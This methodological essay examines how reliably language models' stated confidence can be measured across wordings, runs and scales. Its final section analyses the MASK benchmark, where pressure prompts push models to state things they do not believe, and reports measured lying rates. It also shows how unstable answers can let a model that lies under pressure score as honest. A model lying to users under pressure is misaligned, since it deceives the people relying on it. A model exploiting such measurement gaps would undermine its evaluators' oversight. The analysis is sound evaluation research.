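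Models often report confidence using only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on the usual 0–100 scale. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

Stated confidence can also vary much more on individual questions than the average suggests. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten wordings, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times.

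### Rewording the request for confidence

The robustness score of 0.986 comes from rewording the instruction to answer. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence instead, robustness fell to 0.913, meaning the average standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 8.7 points. The seven versions of the request changed the scale, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked for a phrase such as "Highly Likely". The researchers converted the phrases to numbers with a fixed table, which may account for some of the increase.

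*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence again in two other ways. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. The confidence scores changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. Sonnet ran at its provider's default temperature, so some of the change in its scores may be variation between runs.

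Correlations are more reassuring. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similarly worded requests for a confidence score between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. If the two requests count as parallel forms, this correlation estimates the reliability of a single score, and it is well above the 0.50 assumed earlier. However, the comparison covers only a small change of wording on one scale. A correlation also would not reveal whether one request raised or lowered all the scores by the same amount, which would matter for a fixed threshold.

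### Numbers, labels and decisions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) kept the questions and models the same and changed only how the models reported confidence. Each of five small Qwen2.5 models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. The rank correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

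The decisions also conflict with the numbers more directly. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that was really 90% confident should therefore always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

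The correlation is weak partly because 87% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation. This cannot explain why labels and decisions also correlate weakly, because that comparison does not use the numbers. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

For larger models, the main evidence is that Cacioli found no correlation between results on the keep-or-withdraw battery and stated confidence on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models made choices on the battery that tracked correctness, but their confidence ratings on MMLU had AUROCs of just 0.498 to 0.565.

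The comparison used different questions for each format. It also covered only 20 models, so the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.45 in either direction. Cacioli asked each model each battery question only once and had not yet measured test-retest reliability, so error in the battery scores could be hiding a relationship. He also notes that the choices may partly reflect a general tendency to keep or withdraw answers.

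Even the range of the scale can matter. Dai and Wang found that a 0–20 scale gave a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′ than a 0–100 scale for every model they tested (for example, 0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 against 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick). They calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of from the answers to the task, as is usual, so their ratios can't be compared with Servajean and Servajean's. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings still clustered near the top, which suggests that they depended more on which numbers were familiar than on positions on the scale.

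Expressing confidence in words avoids the tendency to favor round numbers, but the words need interpretation. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages what range of probabilities a model's hedging phrases conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language, so the measurement also depends on the reader. Hedging phrases were still better calibrated than stated numbers on multiple-choice questions. Agreement between repeated answers was better calibrated than either, and token probabilities were the best calibrated.

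### Overstated and unreadable confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked their five main models, all small, for confidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answer tokens.

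Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove the overconfidence. For four of the five models, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32-point figure comes from a single version of the question prompt because too few replies to the other versions contained a readable number. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probabilities, so an evaluator could not correct these models' stated confidence by subtracting the same large gap on every benchmark.

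Unreadable replies were a separate problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the share of replies from which software could extract a confidence figure. For Mistral 7B after the baseline question prompt, this share was 0.2% on SST-2, 0.6% on AG News and 42.4% on MMLU-Pro. After the prompt that ended with "The answer is:", it was at least 95% on every benchmark. The request for confidence was identical in both cases. The baseline prompt for multiple-choice questions told the model to reply with only a letter, and the model may have kept following that instruction.

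Asking for a percentage raised the share of readable replies after the baseline prompt to 32% on SST-2 and 64% on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who averaged over all the prompts would see a moderate rate of 60% to 70% and might not notice that one prompt caused most of the missing data. Dropping the unreadable replies can also bias the results, because they may differ from the readable ones.

Filling the gaps can be worse than dropping them. The effect of the 980 artificial 50s that Cacioli's software gave GPT-oss-120B is easy to work out. Suppose that the missing ratings are unrelated to whether the answer is right. A randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one both have real ratings only 12% of the time (0.347²). All other pairs involve at least one artificial 50 and on average contribute about 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.80 for the real ratings, the expected result is

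0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.54

which is close to the 0.530 that Cacioli first reported.

The first version of the atlas presented the false profile as a distinct way for a model to fail, with the most variable confidence of all 33 models. Because the smaller GPT-oss-20B seemed to do much better, Cacioli also concluded that training mattered more than size. He withdrew both claims after re-examining the raw replies and finding that the larger model had never stated 50 itself.

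Split-half reliability did not reveal the mistake, because software that makes the same error throughout the data produces consistent scores. The correlation for overall discrimination was 0.893 in the first version and 0.868 in the second.

### Ranking models, comparing domains and judging single answers

Cacioli obtained the 0.868 by randomly splitting the questions into two halves, calculating each model's AUROC on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across the 33 models. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for the full set of 1,500 questions. This supports a broad ranking of models by how well their confidence separates right from wrong answers.

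A split-half reliability of 0.93 is too low to support fine distinctions among the top-ranked models. The 33 AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.090, so the standard error of measurement is 0.090 × √(1 − 0.93), or 0.024. Two models must differ by about 0.07 for the difference to be clear, and the 12 models ranked just below the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, are all within 0.07 of it. The two halves also share the same prompt, format and run, so the coefficient does not include error from any of those.

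Comparisons between domains are much less reliable for individual models. Cacioli sorted the questions into six domains of 250 and calculated an AUROC for each. The median correlation between a model's six domain scores on one half of the questions and its scores on the other half was only 0.157, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.27 for the full set. The main reason is that AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and good models make few errors. Half of the domain scores are based on 20 errors or fewer.

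By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability to 0.70 would take about six times as many questions, or nearly 1,600 per domain. MMLU has only 987 questions in its humanities group.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on natural science, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise. But the science score rests on only seven errors, and its interval is narrow, from 0.470 to 0.497. The interval comes from resampling the observed data, so it cannot account for kinds of error that did not occur among those seven. The difference may be real, but the interval makes it look more certain than it is.

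The average advantage on applied questions is much more repeatable than any one model's advantage. Mean AUROC across models was 0.750 on applied questions, 0.655 on formal reasoning and 0.662 on natural science, and it was highest on applied questions in both halves of all 50 random splits. The size of each model's own advantage had a split-half correlation of only 0.25. The Stroop task shows the same pattern of a stable average effect with unstable individual differences.

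For single answers, the atlas contains one direct retest. Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later with the same prompt and settings, at temperature 0. On the 598 questions common to both runs, correctness agreed 98.5% of the time, and the published error counts imply a correlation of about 0.87. The confidence ratings correlated at 0.71, so they were less repeatable than correctness. GLM-5's overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, although the number of errors barely changed, from 35 to 38. An undetected model update could explain part of the difference.

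A reliability of 0.71 is high enough to sort a large set of answers into those to check first and those that can wait, but too low to give much weight to a difference between 85 and 90 on two particular questions. Using stated confidence to choose between conflicting answers to the same question is harder still. The low sensitivity that Xia and colleagues found suggests that stated confidence depends mostly on the question, so a model that answers tungsten on one run and platinum on the next may state a confidence of about 95 both times.

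## Whether unstable answers make confidence uninterpretable

A model asked which metal has the highest melting point might answer tungsten with 95% confidence on one run and platinum with 95% confidence on the next. These figures conflict, because only one answer can be right. The strong form of the claim is that neither figure means anything, because neither answer counts as the model's own.

### What a confidence figure can be about

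Each run produces a definite answer that an evaluator can mark right or wrong, but the confidence figure beside it is hard to interpret because it could refer to several things. Suppose a model answers tungsten on 70% of runs with one wording and platinum on the other 30%. Across all acceptable wordings and orders, it answers tungsten 60% of the time. On the run in question, it answered platinum.

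| Confidence in | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | Is the answer just given right? | 0%, because platinum is wrong |
| The next answer | How often would a new run of this prompt be right? | 70% |
| The model's ability on the question | How often is the model right over all acceptable wordings, orders and runs? | 60% |

All three quantities are well defined. They are guaranteed to be equal only when the model gives the same answer under every condition, and then they are all 0% or all 100%. Instability therefore makes a confidence figure ambiguous, but an evaluator can resolve this by asking the model for a specific one of the three and scoring it against the matching outcome.

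In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate their chance of solving each problem before answering, and then the probability that their answer was right. On mathematics problems, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.500 before answering to 0.791 afterwards. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.767 to 0.695, though the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.4's figures rose by at most 0.04 in any domain. Seeing the answer made a clear difference in only one of the six comparisons. Kale ran the models at temperature 0 and scored both estimates against the same single answer, so the study doesn't show how well the earlier estimate would predict success over repeated runs.

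An evaluator can test a model's confidence in a particular answer only by comparing different answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) explain why with an example in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states those figures as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to one question.

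The researchers then sampled 30 responses per question from nine open models and paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher confidence in 56.1% of pairs when the models rated themselves from 0 to 100, and in 62.3% when the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to judging its answer correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. The published formula gives no credit for ties, which may understate how well the 0–100 ratings performed, since models often repeat the same few values. Even so, these models' ratings contained little information about which of their own conflicting answers was right.

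### Calibration without stability

Stable answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for calibrated confidence. A model that guesses evenly among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though two runs agree only a quarter of the time. A model that always picks the alphabetically first option, however the options are arranged, never changes its answer. If alphabetical order is unrelated to correctness, that model is right 25% of the time, so if it always states 95% confidence, it overstates its accuracy by 70 percentage points.

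A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and the guesser is one. A defender could reply that a constant 25% is a trivial success, because a figure that never varies cannot help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

The objection doesn't hold for a slightly more capable guesser. Suppose it knows the answer to a third of the questions, can rule out two of the four options on another third, and knows nothing about the rest. It guesses among the remaining options and states its confidence as 100%, 50% or 25%, depending on how many remain. It is calibrated at every level and has an AUROC of 0.84, although two runs give the same answer only 58% of the time. Its stated confidence is informative and can be soundly interpreted, so the strong form of the claim is false for confidence.

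In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Raising the temperature makes sampled answers less stable. Cacioli calculated the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that its token probabilities removed. For three of the four models, this share stayed nearly flat as the temperature rose, even though accuracy fell. Stated confidence might behave differently from token probabilities.

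### The ceiling on confidence about the question

Instability limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones if the confidence depends only on the question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and used that rate as the confidence in every answer to the question. The calibration error was zero, but the AUROC was 0.83.

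The exact value is 5/6. Questions with a high p supply more of the right answers, so the success rates behind right answers have density 2p, while those behind wrong answers have density 2(1 − p). Take a right answer to a question with success rate p. The probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes from a question with a lower rate is

∫₀ᵖ 2(1 − u) du = 2p − p²

Averaging this over all right answers gives

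AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

Two runs differ in correctness on a third of these questions. Only information about the particular answer could raise the AUROC, because p, the probability of a correct answer, already reflects everything about the question that affects correctness. Single answers are also a noisy standard for judging confidence. By the attenuation formula, confidence equal to p would correlate at only √(1/3), or 0.58, with correctness on one run.

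The maximum AUROC for confidence about the question depends on how success rates are distributed across questions. If a model gets each question right 70% of the time, the maximum is 0.5, which is no better than chance. If it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, the maximum is 1.

A model can be consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48.2% of them and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the number of right answers out of ten predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.999. Computing that number requires an answer key, so it can't serve as a confidence score, but it estimates the highest AUROC that one could reach. The model's stated confidence had an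 AUROC of only 0.554, and unstable answers explain almost none of the gap between that and a perfect score of 1.

### Why calibration on one prompt may not generalize

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The standard error of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, so noise between runs matters little and one run per question is enough. But if another wording lowers accuracy to 60% while stated confidence stays at 80%, the calibration error rises from zero to 0.20. Testing more questions with the original wording would not reveal this error.

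Changes this large do occur in small models. Moving an instruction lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on AG News by 47 points, and its confidence would have had to fall by as much to stay equally well calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore report calibration separately for every combination of model, benchmark and prompt. They also found that one choice in how to calculate confidence from the answer labels' probabilities changed each combination's calibration error by an average of 0.149.

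Pooling results from several wordings can hide the same problem. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) gives an example in which 80% confidence is accurate for two groups of questions combined, but only 65% of the answers in one group are right, so 95% must be right in the other. If the two groups were two wordings, confidence would be 15 points too high for someone who always used the wording with 65% accuracy, even though the pooled calibration was perfect.

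A calibration result from one prompt is still interpretable. It supports a claim about other questions asked in the same way, but not the claim that the model is calibrated no matter how questions are asked.

### Disagreement between runs as information

The strong form treats instability as damage to a measurement. A long line of work treats it as a measurement in its own right. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. The share of samples that agree with that answer can then serve as its confidence. Semantic entropy, from the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, uses the whole spread of answers. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers with the same meaning, then

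semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of the answer shares is zero when every sample agrees. With natural logarithms, it is 0.80 when three answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.39 when four answers have equal shares.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues make the most ambitious argument for this view in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. When such a model gave one answer on about 70% of runs at temperature 1, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This held across several model families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, as long as the models replied in a word or a sentence.

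Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually follows. If answers the model gives 70% of the time were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by making those answers slightly less probable. Training should produce this easy improvement, provided the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. The researchers fully prove only one of the argument's three steps, but their experiments support its predictions.

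These models need some instability to be calibrated in this way. A base model that was right on 70% of a set of questions but never changed an answer would have an agreement rate of 100% and be overconfident by 30 points. The result does not carry over to most chatbots, because step-by-step reasoning and instruction training by reinforcement learning both broke the calibration.

Agreement can still be useful when it isn't calibrated. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with stated confidence on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models and ten samples per question. They divided the Brier score into three parts:

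Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is overall accuracy, and the calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and the accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and a, so it measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| | Stated confidence | Agreement |
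|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (15 bins) | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 |

Agreement had about twice the resolution of a single confidence rating, which more than made up for its worse calibration, but it took about ten times as much compute. A fairer test would have compared it with the average of ten confidence ratings, though averaging would help little if the ratings hardly vary between runs.

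#### Errors that never change

Agreement between repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's false answers on one question set were identical across all ten runs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while consistent errors stay as frequent or become more so. Any method based on agreement would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

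Starting a new chat does not help much either. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 answers from Qwen2.5-7B that stayed wrong after one request to answer again. Asking the same questions in a fresh chat corrected none of them. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, so the model could change its replies.

#### Answers that differ because several are right

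Disagreement is also misleading when a question has more than one correct answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 responses, six name acetaminophen, twelve name ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3.

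One test used factual questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its average agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Its stated confidence fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%, and was far too high throughout. Because agreement can fall while accuracy rises, an evaluator should check how many correct answers a question allows before treating disagreement as doubt.

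### Whether disagreement between wordings is information too

Suppose that a model at temperature 0 gives the correct answer, tungsten, under six wordings of a question and platinum under the other four, and always gives the same answer to the same wording. Agreement between runs is 100% for every wording, including the four that produce the wrong answer. Agreement between wordings is 60%, which is the right figure for the model's ability on the question. The 60% is also useful to a user who has typed one of these wordings, because the user doesn't know whether that wording produces the right answer.

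*Just rephrase it!* (2024) used this idea to estimate confidence. It had small Llama 2 and Mistral models rephrase multiple-choice questions, then took the share of answers that agreed across ten rephrasings. This greatly improved calibration under greedy decoding, which otherwise gives no spread of answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured uncertainty by disagreement across seven rewordings, alongside models' own ratings.

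*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) says that resampling mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, while rewording adds information about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. However, variation across resampled answers can also reflect a lack of knowledge. For example, a model with no knowledge of melting points may name four different metals over repeated runs of the same prompt.

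Rewording can also show what kind of error a model has made. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects from errors that recur under every phrasing. If a rewording with no added hints produces the right answer, the model didn't need new information to produce it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) recommends treating right answers that depend on the wording with as much caution as wrong answers that do. This is good advice for someone without an answer key, who can't tell the two apart. But the paper classifies questions with a single cut-off, so it treats an answer that just misses the cut-off the same as one that changes with every wording.

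When a model's answers differ across paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning, the disagreement is information about the model's ability on that question. Disagreement between option orders needs more careful interpretation, because a preference for one position can hide this ability, as it did in Phi-3-mini's answers about the radiator.

### How models produce stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that stated confidence mostly does not come directly from the probabilities behind an answer. If it did, it would reflect how likely the model was to give that answer again. They examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and rated its confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the model's internal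 state at the line break right after the answer explained 38%.

That state also affects the rating. When the researchers copied it from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. In another experiment, blocking the model's access to the question and answer while it produced the rating had no more effect than a control. Blocking access to the line break had about twice the effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for its confidence.

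This suggests that stated confidence is about the particular answer given, even when another run would have produced a different one. However, the 38% comes from comparing different questions, so it may partly reflect how hard each question was. The finding is compatible with the low sensitivity that Xia and colleagues measured, because a model can evaluate each answer and still rate two conflicting answers almost equally.

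Other experiments suggest that the evaluation depends partly on factors other than correctness. According to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the internal components that inflate stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

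Measures of confidence can also diverge when the answer stays the same. Tran tracked several measures through the same conversations. As the user kept asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell but the probability of the answer's text often rose, while accuracy stayed flat. The drop in stated confidence was mostly specific to this model.

### Measuring answers and confidence together

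An evaluator can find out what a model's confidence is about by varying wording, option order and run in one crossed design, and recording both the answer and the confidence from every call. Let X be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let Y be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Generalizability theory divides the covariance of two scores into components just as it divides the variance of one. For a given wording and order, and leaving aside the three-way interaction, the covariance across questions is

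cov(X, Y) = σ_XY(q) + σ_XY(qw) + σ_XY(qo) + σ_XY(r)

| Component | When it is positive | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Question, σ_XY(q) | Confidence is higher on questions that the model more often gets right over all conditions | 0.020 |
| Question × wording, σ_XY(qw) | Confidence falls on the questions that a particular wording makes harder | 0.001 |
| Question × order, σ_XY(qo) | Confidence falls on the questions that a particular order makes harder | 0 |
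| Run, σ_XY(r) | Confidence is higher on those runs of a prompt that give the right answer | 0.001 |

The question component shows whether confidence tracks the model's ability on the question. The two interactions show whether it also tracks the chance that the next answer to this exact prompt will be right. The run component shows whether confidence tracks the particular answer given.

In the example that introduced generalizability theory, X had a variance of 0.195 across questions for a fixed wording and order. If Y has a variance of 0.017, the covariance of 0.022 gives an observed correlation of 0.022/√(0.195 × 0.017), or 0.38. A reader could not tell from the correlation alone that 91% of the covariance comes from differences between questions, which makes confidence almost useless for choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

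The evaluator can estimate the components of the covariance by pairing one call's correctness with another call's confidence. Pairing two runs of the same prompt removes the run component, which lowers the covariance from 0.022 to 0.021. Pairing calls that differ in both wording and order leaves only the question component, 0.020. Pairing calls that differ only in wording or only in order separates the two interactions.

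Testing 200 questions with four wordings, four orders and two runs produces 6,400 answers, each with a confidence figure. Separating run-to-run differences from the effects of wording and order requires at least two runs per prompt at a temperature above zero. Researchers can use the same data to check whether the model is calibrated under each wording and order separately.

Each study described here covers part of this design. Karmakar and Chatterjee collected answers and confidence under five prompts, but they ran each prompt only once, with greedy decoding, and did no systematic reordering. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 runs but did not vary the wording. Xia and colleagues varied the instructions and the runs in separate experiments, so their data cannot show the combined effect of the two.

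The wording of the request for confidence should be another facet. Xia and colleagues found that changing this request moved the figures more than changing the instruction to answer did. If the evaluator uses only one wording, the question component may partly reflect how that wording affects confidence on particular questions. Asking for confidence in a follow-up message lets the evaluator try several wordings on the same answer.

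## Whether unstable answers make honesty tests uninterpretable

An evaluator can use an answer key to check a model's confidence figure, but not its honesty. If a model's output states that platinum melts at a higher temperature than tungsten, the statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true.

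A test of lying therefore needs a belief to compare with the statement. If a model's answers change between runs, the evaluator may record the wrong belief, or the model may have no belief to record. This makes the strong form of the claim more plausible for honesty than for confidence, since a guessing model can still be well calibrated.

### How MASK tests for lying

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a proposition with one variable part, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 or whether it was above 5%. People wrote the pressure prompts, which give the model a reason to state something false. In an invented example, the model answers customers for a maker of platinum crucibles, and a buyer asks whether tungsten withstands more heat.

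Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard page gives the order of the steps:

1. The evaluator runs the pressure prompt once and records the model's statement.
2. Without any pressure, the evaluator asks the model directly about the proposition three times. If the answers vary, the model has "no belief".
3. If the answers agree and the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, the evaluator asks two related questions once each. For the crucibles, one might be which of the two metals would melt first in a slowly heated furnace. If either reply conflicts with the direct answers, the model again has "no belief".
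4. Another language model extracts the position that each reply commits to, and software compares the statement with the belief.

An example counts as honest if the two match and as a lie if they differ. In a third group of examples, the model was evasive under pressure or had no belief. The honesty score, 1 − P(lie), is the share of all examples that are not lies, so examples in the third group raise the score as much as honest ones do. The procedure does not test for intent. The writers tried to build intent into the scenarios instead.

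A stricter measure, Lying@10, repeats the pressure prompt ten times and counts the example as a lie if any of the ten statements contradicts the belief.

The procedure skips the belief check for about 27% of the examples because the prompt contains the relevant fact, and it assumes that the model believes that fact. The extraction step also adds some error. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic result matched theirs in 86.4% of cases.

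### Contradictions without lies

Suppose that a model has no tendency to lie and that pressure has no effect on it. Asked whether tungsten has a higher melting point than platinum, it says yes on 90% of runs and no on the other 10%, whatever the prompt. If the evaluator compares one neutral answer with one statement made under pressure, they differ with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A test without a belief check would therefore record a lie 18% of the time. Requiring three matching neutral answers helps. All three match with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 0.73, and when they do, the recorded belief is almost always "yes". The probability of a contradiction is then

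(0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.1³ × 0.9) / 0.73 = 0.101

Asking the neutral question 30 times instead of three would not reduce this rate below 10%. The extra answers give a more certain estimate of the model's belief, but the statement under pressure is still sampled only once, and it is "no" in one run out of ten.

Lying@10 makes this problem much worse. If the model says yes on 90% of runs, the probability that at least one of ten statements contradicts a belief of "yes" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Even if it said yes on 99% of runs, the probability would be nearly 10%.

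The belief check works better when instability is concentrated in some of the questions. Suppose half the questions always get the same answer and the other half get their usual answer on only 60% of runs. Without a check, statement and belief differ on 24% of questions. Only 28% of the unstable questions pass the check by getting three matching answers (0.6³ + 0.4³), so most of the questions that pass are stable, and statement and belief differ on about 10% of those that pass. The two indirect questions would lower this to about 3% if their answers varied independently at the same rates. If every question instead had a stability of 0.8, which is the same average, requiring three matching answers would only lower the mismatch from 32% to 21%.

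#### What repeating one question cannot detect

These calculations assume that the model's answers vary between runs but not between prompts. Repeating one neutral question, as MASK does, cannot detect an answer that depends on the wording.

In the previous section's example, a model at temperature 0 answered tungsten under six wordings of a question and platinum under the other four. Three repetitions of any one wording always agree, so the model always passes the direct check. If the pressure prompt acts like another random wording, the statement contradicts the recorded belief 48% of the time. The two indirect questions would catch some of these cases because their wording differs, but numerical propositions have no indirect questions. Asking three differently worded neutral questions would be a better check and require no more queries, because the model would give matching answers to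 all three only 28% of the time.

### When instability looks like honesty

Instability can also make a model look more honest than it is, because an example with no belief cannot count as a lie. The table compares two imaginary models on yes-or-no questions. Pressure has no effect on one model, but on 40% of runs it reverses the answer the other would otherwise have given. Each question is asked three times neutrally and once with a pressure prompt, and neither model is ever evasive.

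| Stability of every answer | Examples with a belief | Counted as lies: unaffected model | Counted as lies: model that reverses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 11% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 12% | 14% |

As stability falls, the model unaffected by pressure appears to lie more and the other model less. At a stability of 0.6, their scores differ by little more than one percentage point, so the score is almost useless for judging how they respond to pressure.

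Scale AI acknowledges that the honesty score is biased upward for models whose beliefs are unclear. In Ren and colleagues' 2025 results, Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the lowest P(lie), at 13.1%. This gives it an honesty score of 86.9, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4. But Llama was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of examples, compared with 47.6% for Claude, and 73% of Llama's examples were classed as evasion or no belief.

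Of the examples where Llama 3.2 1B counted as either honest or lying, 49% were lies, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a yes-or-no question, a statement unrelated to the model's belief would contradict that belief half the time. The 49% could therefore mean that the small model's statements under pressure were close to random, or that it deliberately lied about half the time.

This bias affects one of Ren and colleagues' main findings from the benchmark, that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Larger models also passed the belief check more often, so some of the correlation could arise because they have more beliefs to contradict. When the researchers excluded examples without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they used an honesty score based on Lying@10. The bias therefore explains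 part of the original correlation but probably not all of it.

A small difference in how software applies the check can have a similar effect. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that a widely available version of MASK had used a stricter belief check than the original. If a stricter check finds no consistent belief in more examples, a model's honesty score can only rise or stay the same. Its measured accuracy would fall, because the usual method counts those examples as inaccurate.

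### How much of a score could be noise

There is a limit to how many lies run-to-run variation can produce by itself. If a model gives its usual yes-or-no answer with probability s, and pressure has no effect, the share of all examples that count as lies is

s³(1 − s) + (1 − s)³s = x(1 − 2x), where x = s(1 − s)

This is at most 12.5%, when s is 0.5. On the examples that skip the belief check, a model that ignored the prompt and answered at random would contradict the given fact half the time. These make up 27% of the examples, so noise could produce an overall rate of at most about 23%.

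Of the 32 models in Ren and colleagues' full results, only three had a P(lie) below 23%, and all three were small. Grok 2 had the highest, at 63.0%. Random variation between runs cannot explain rates like these even in the worst case, but that worst case does not include shifts caused by the wording of the pressure prompt.

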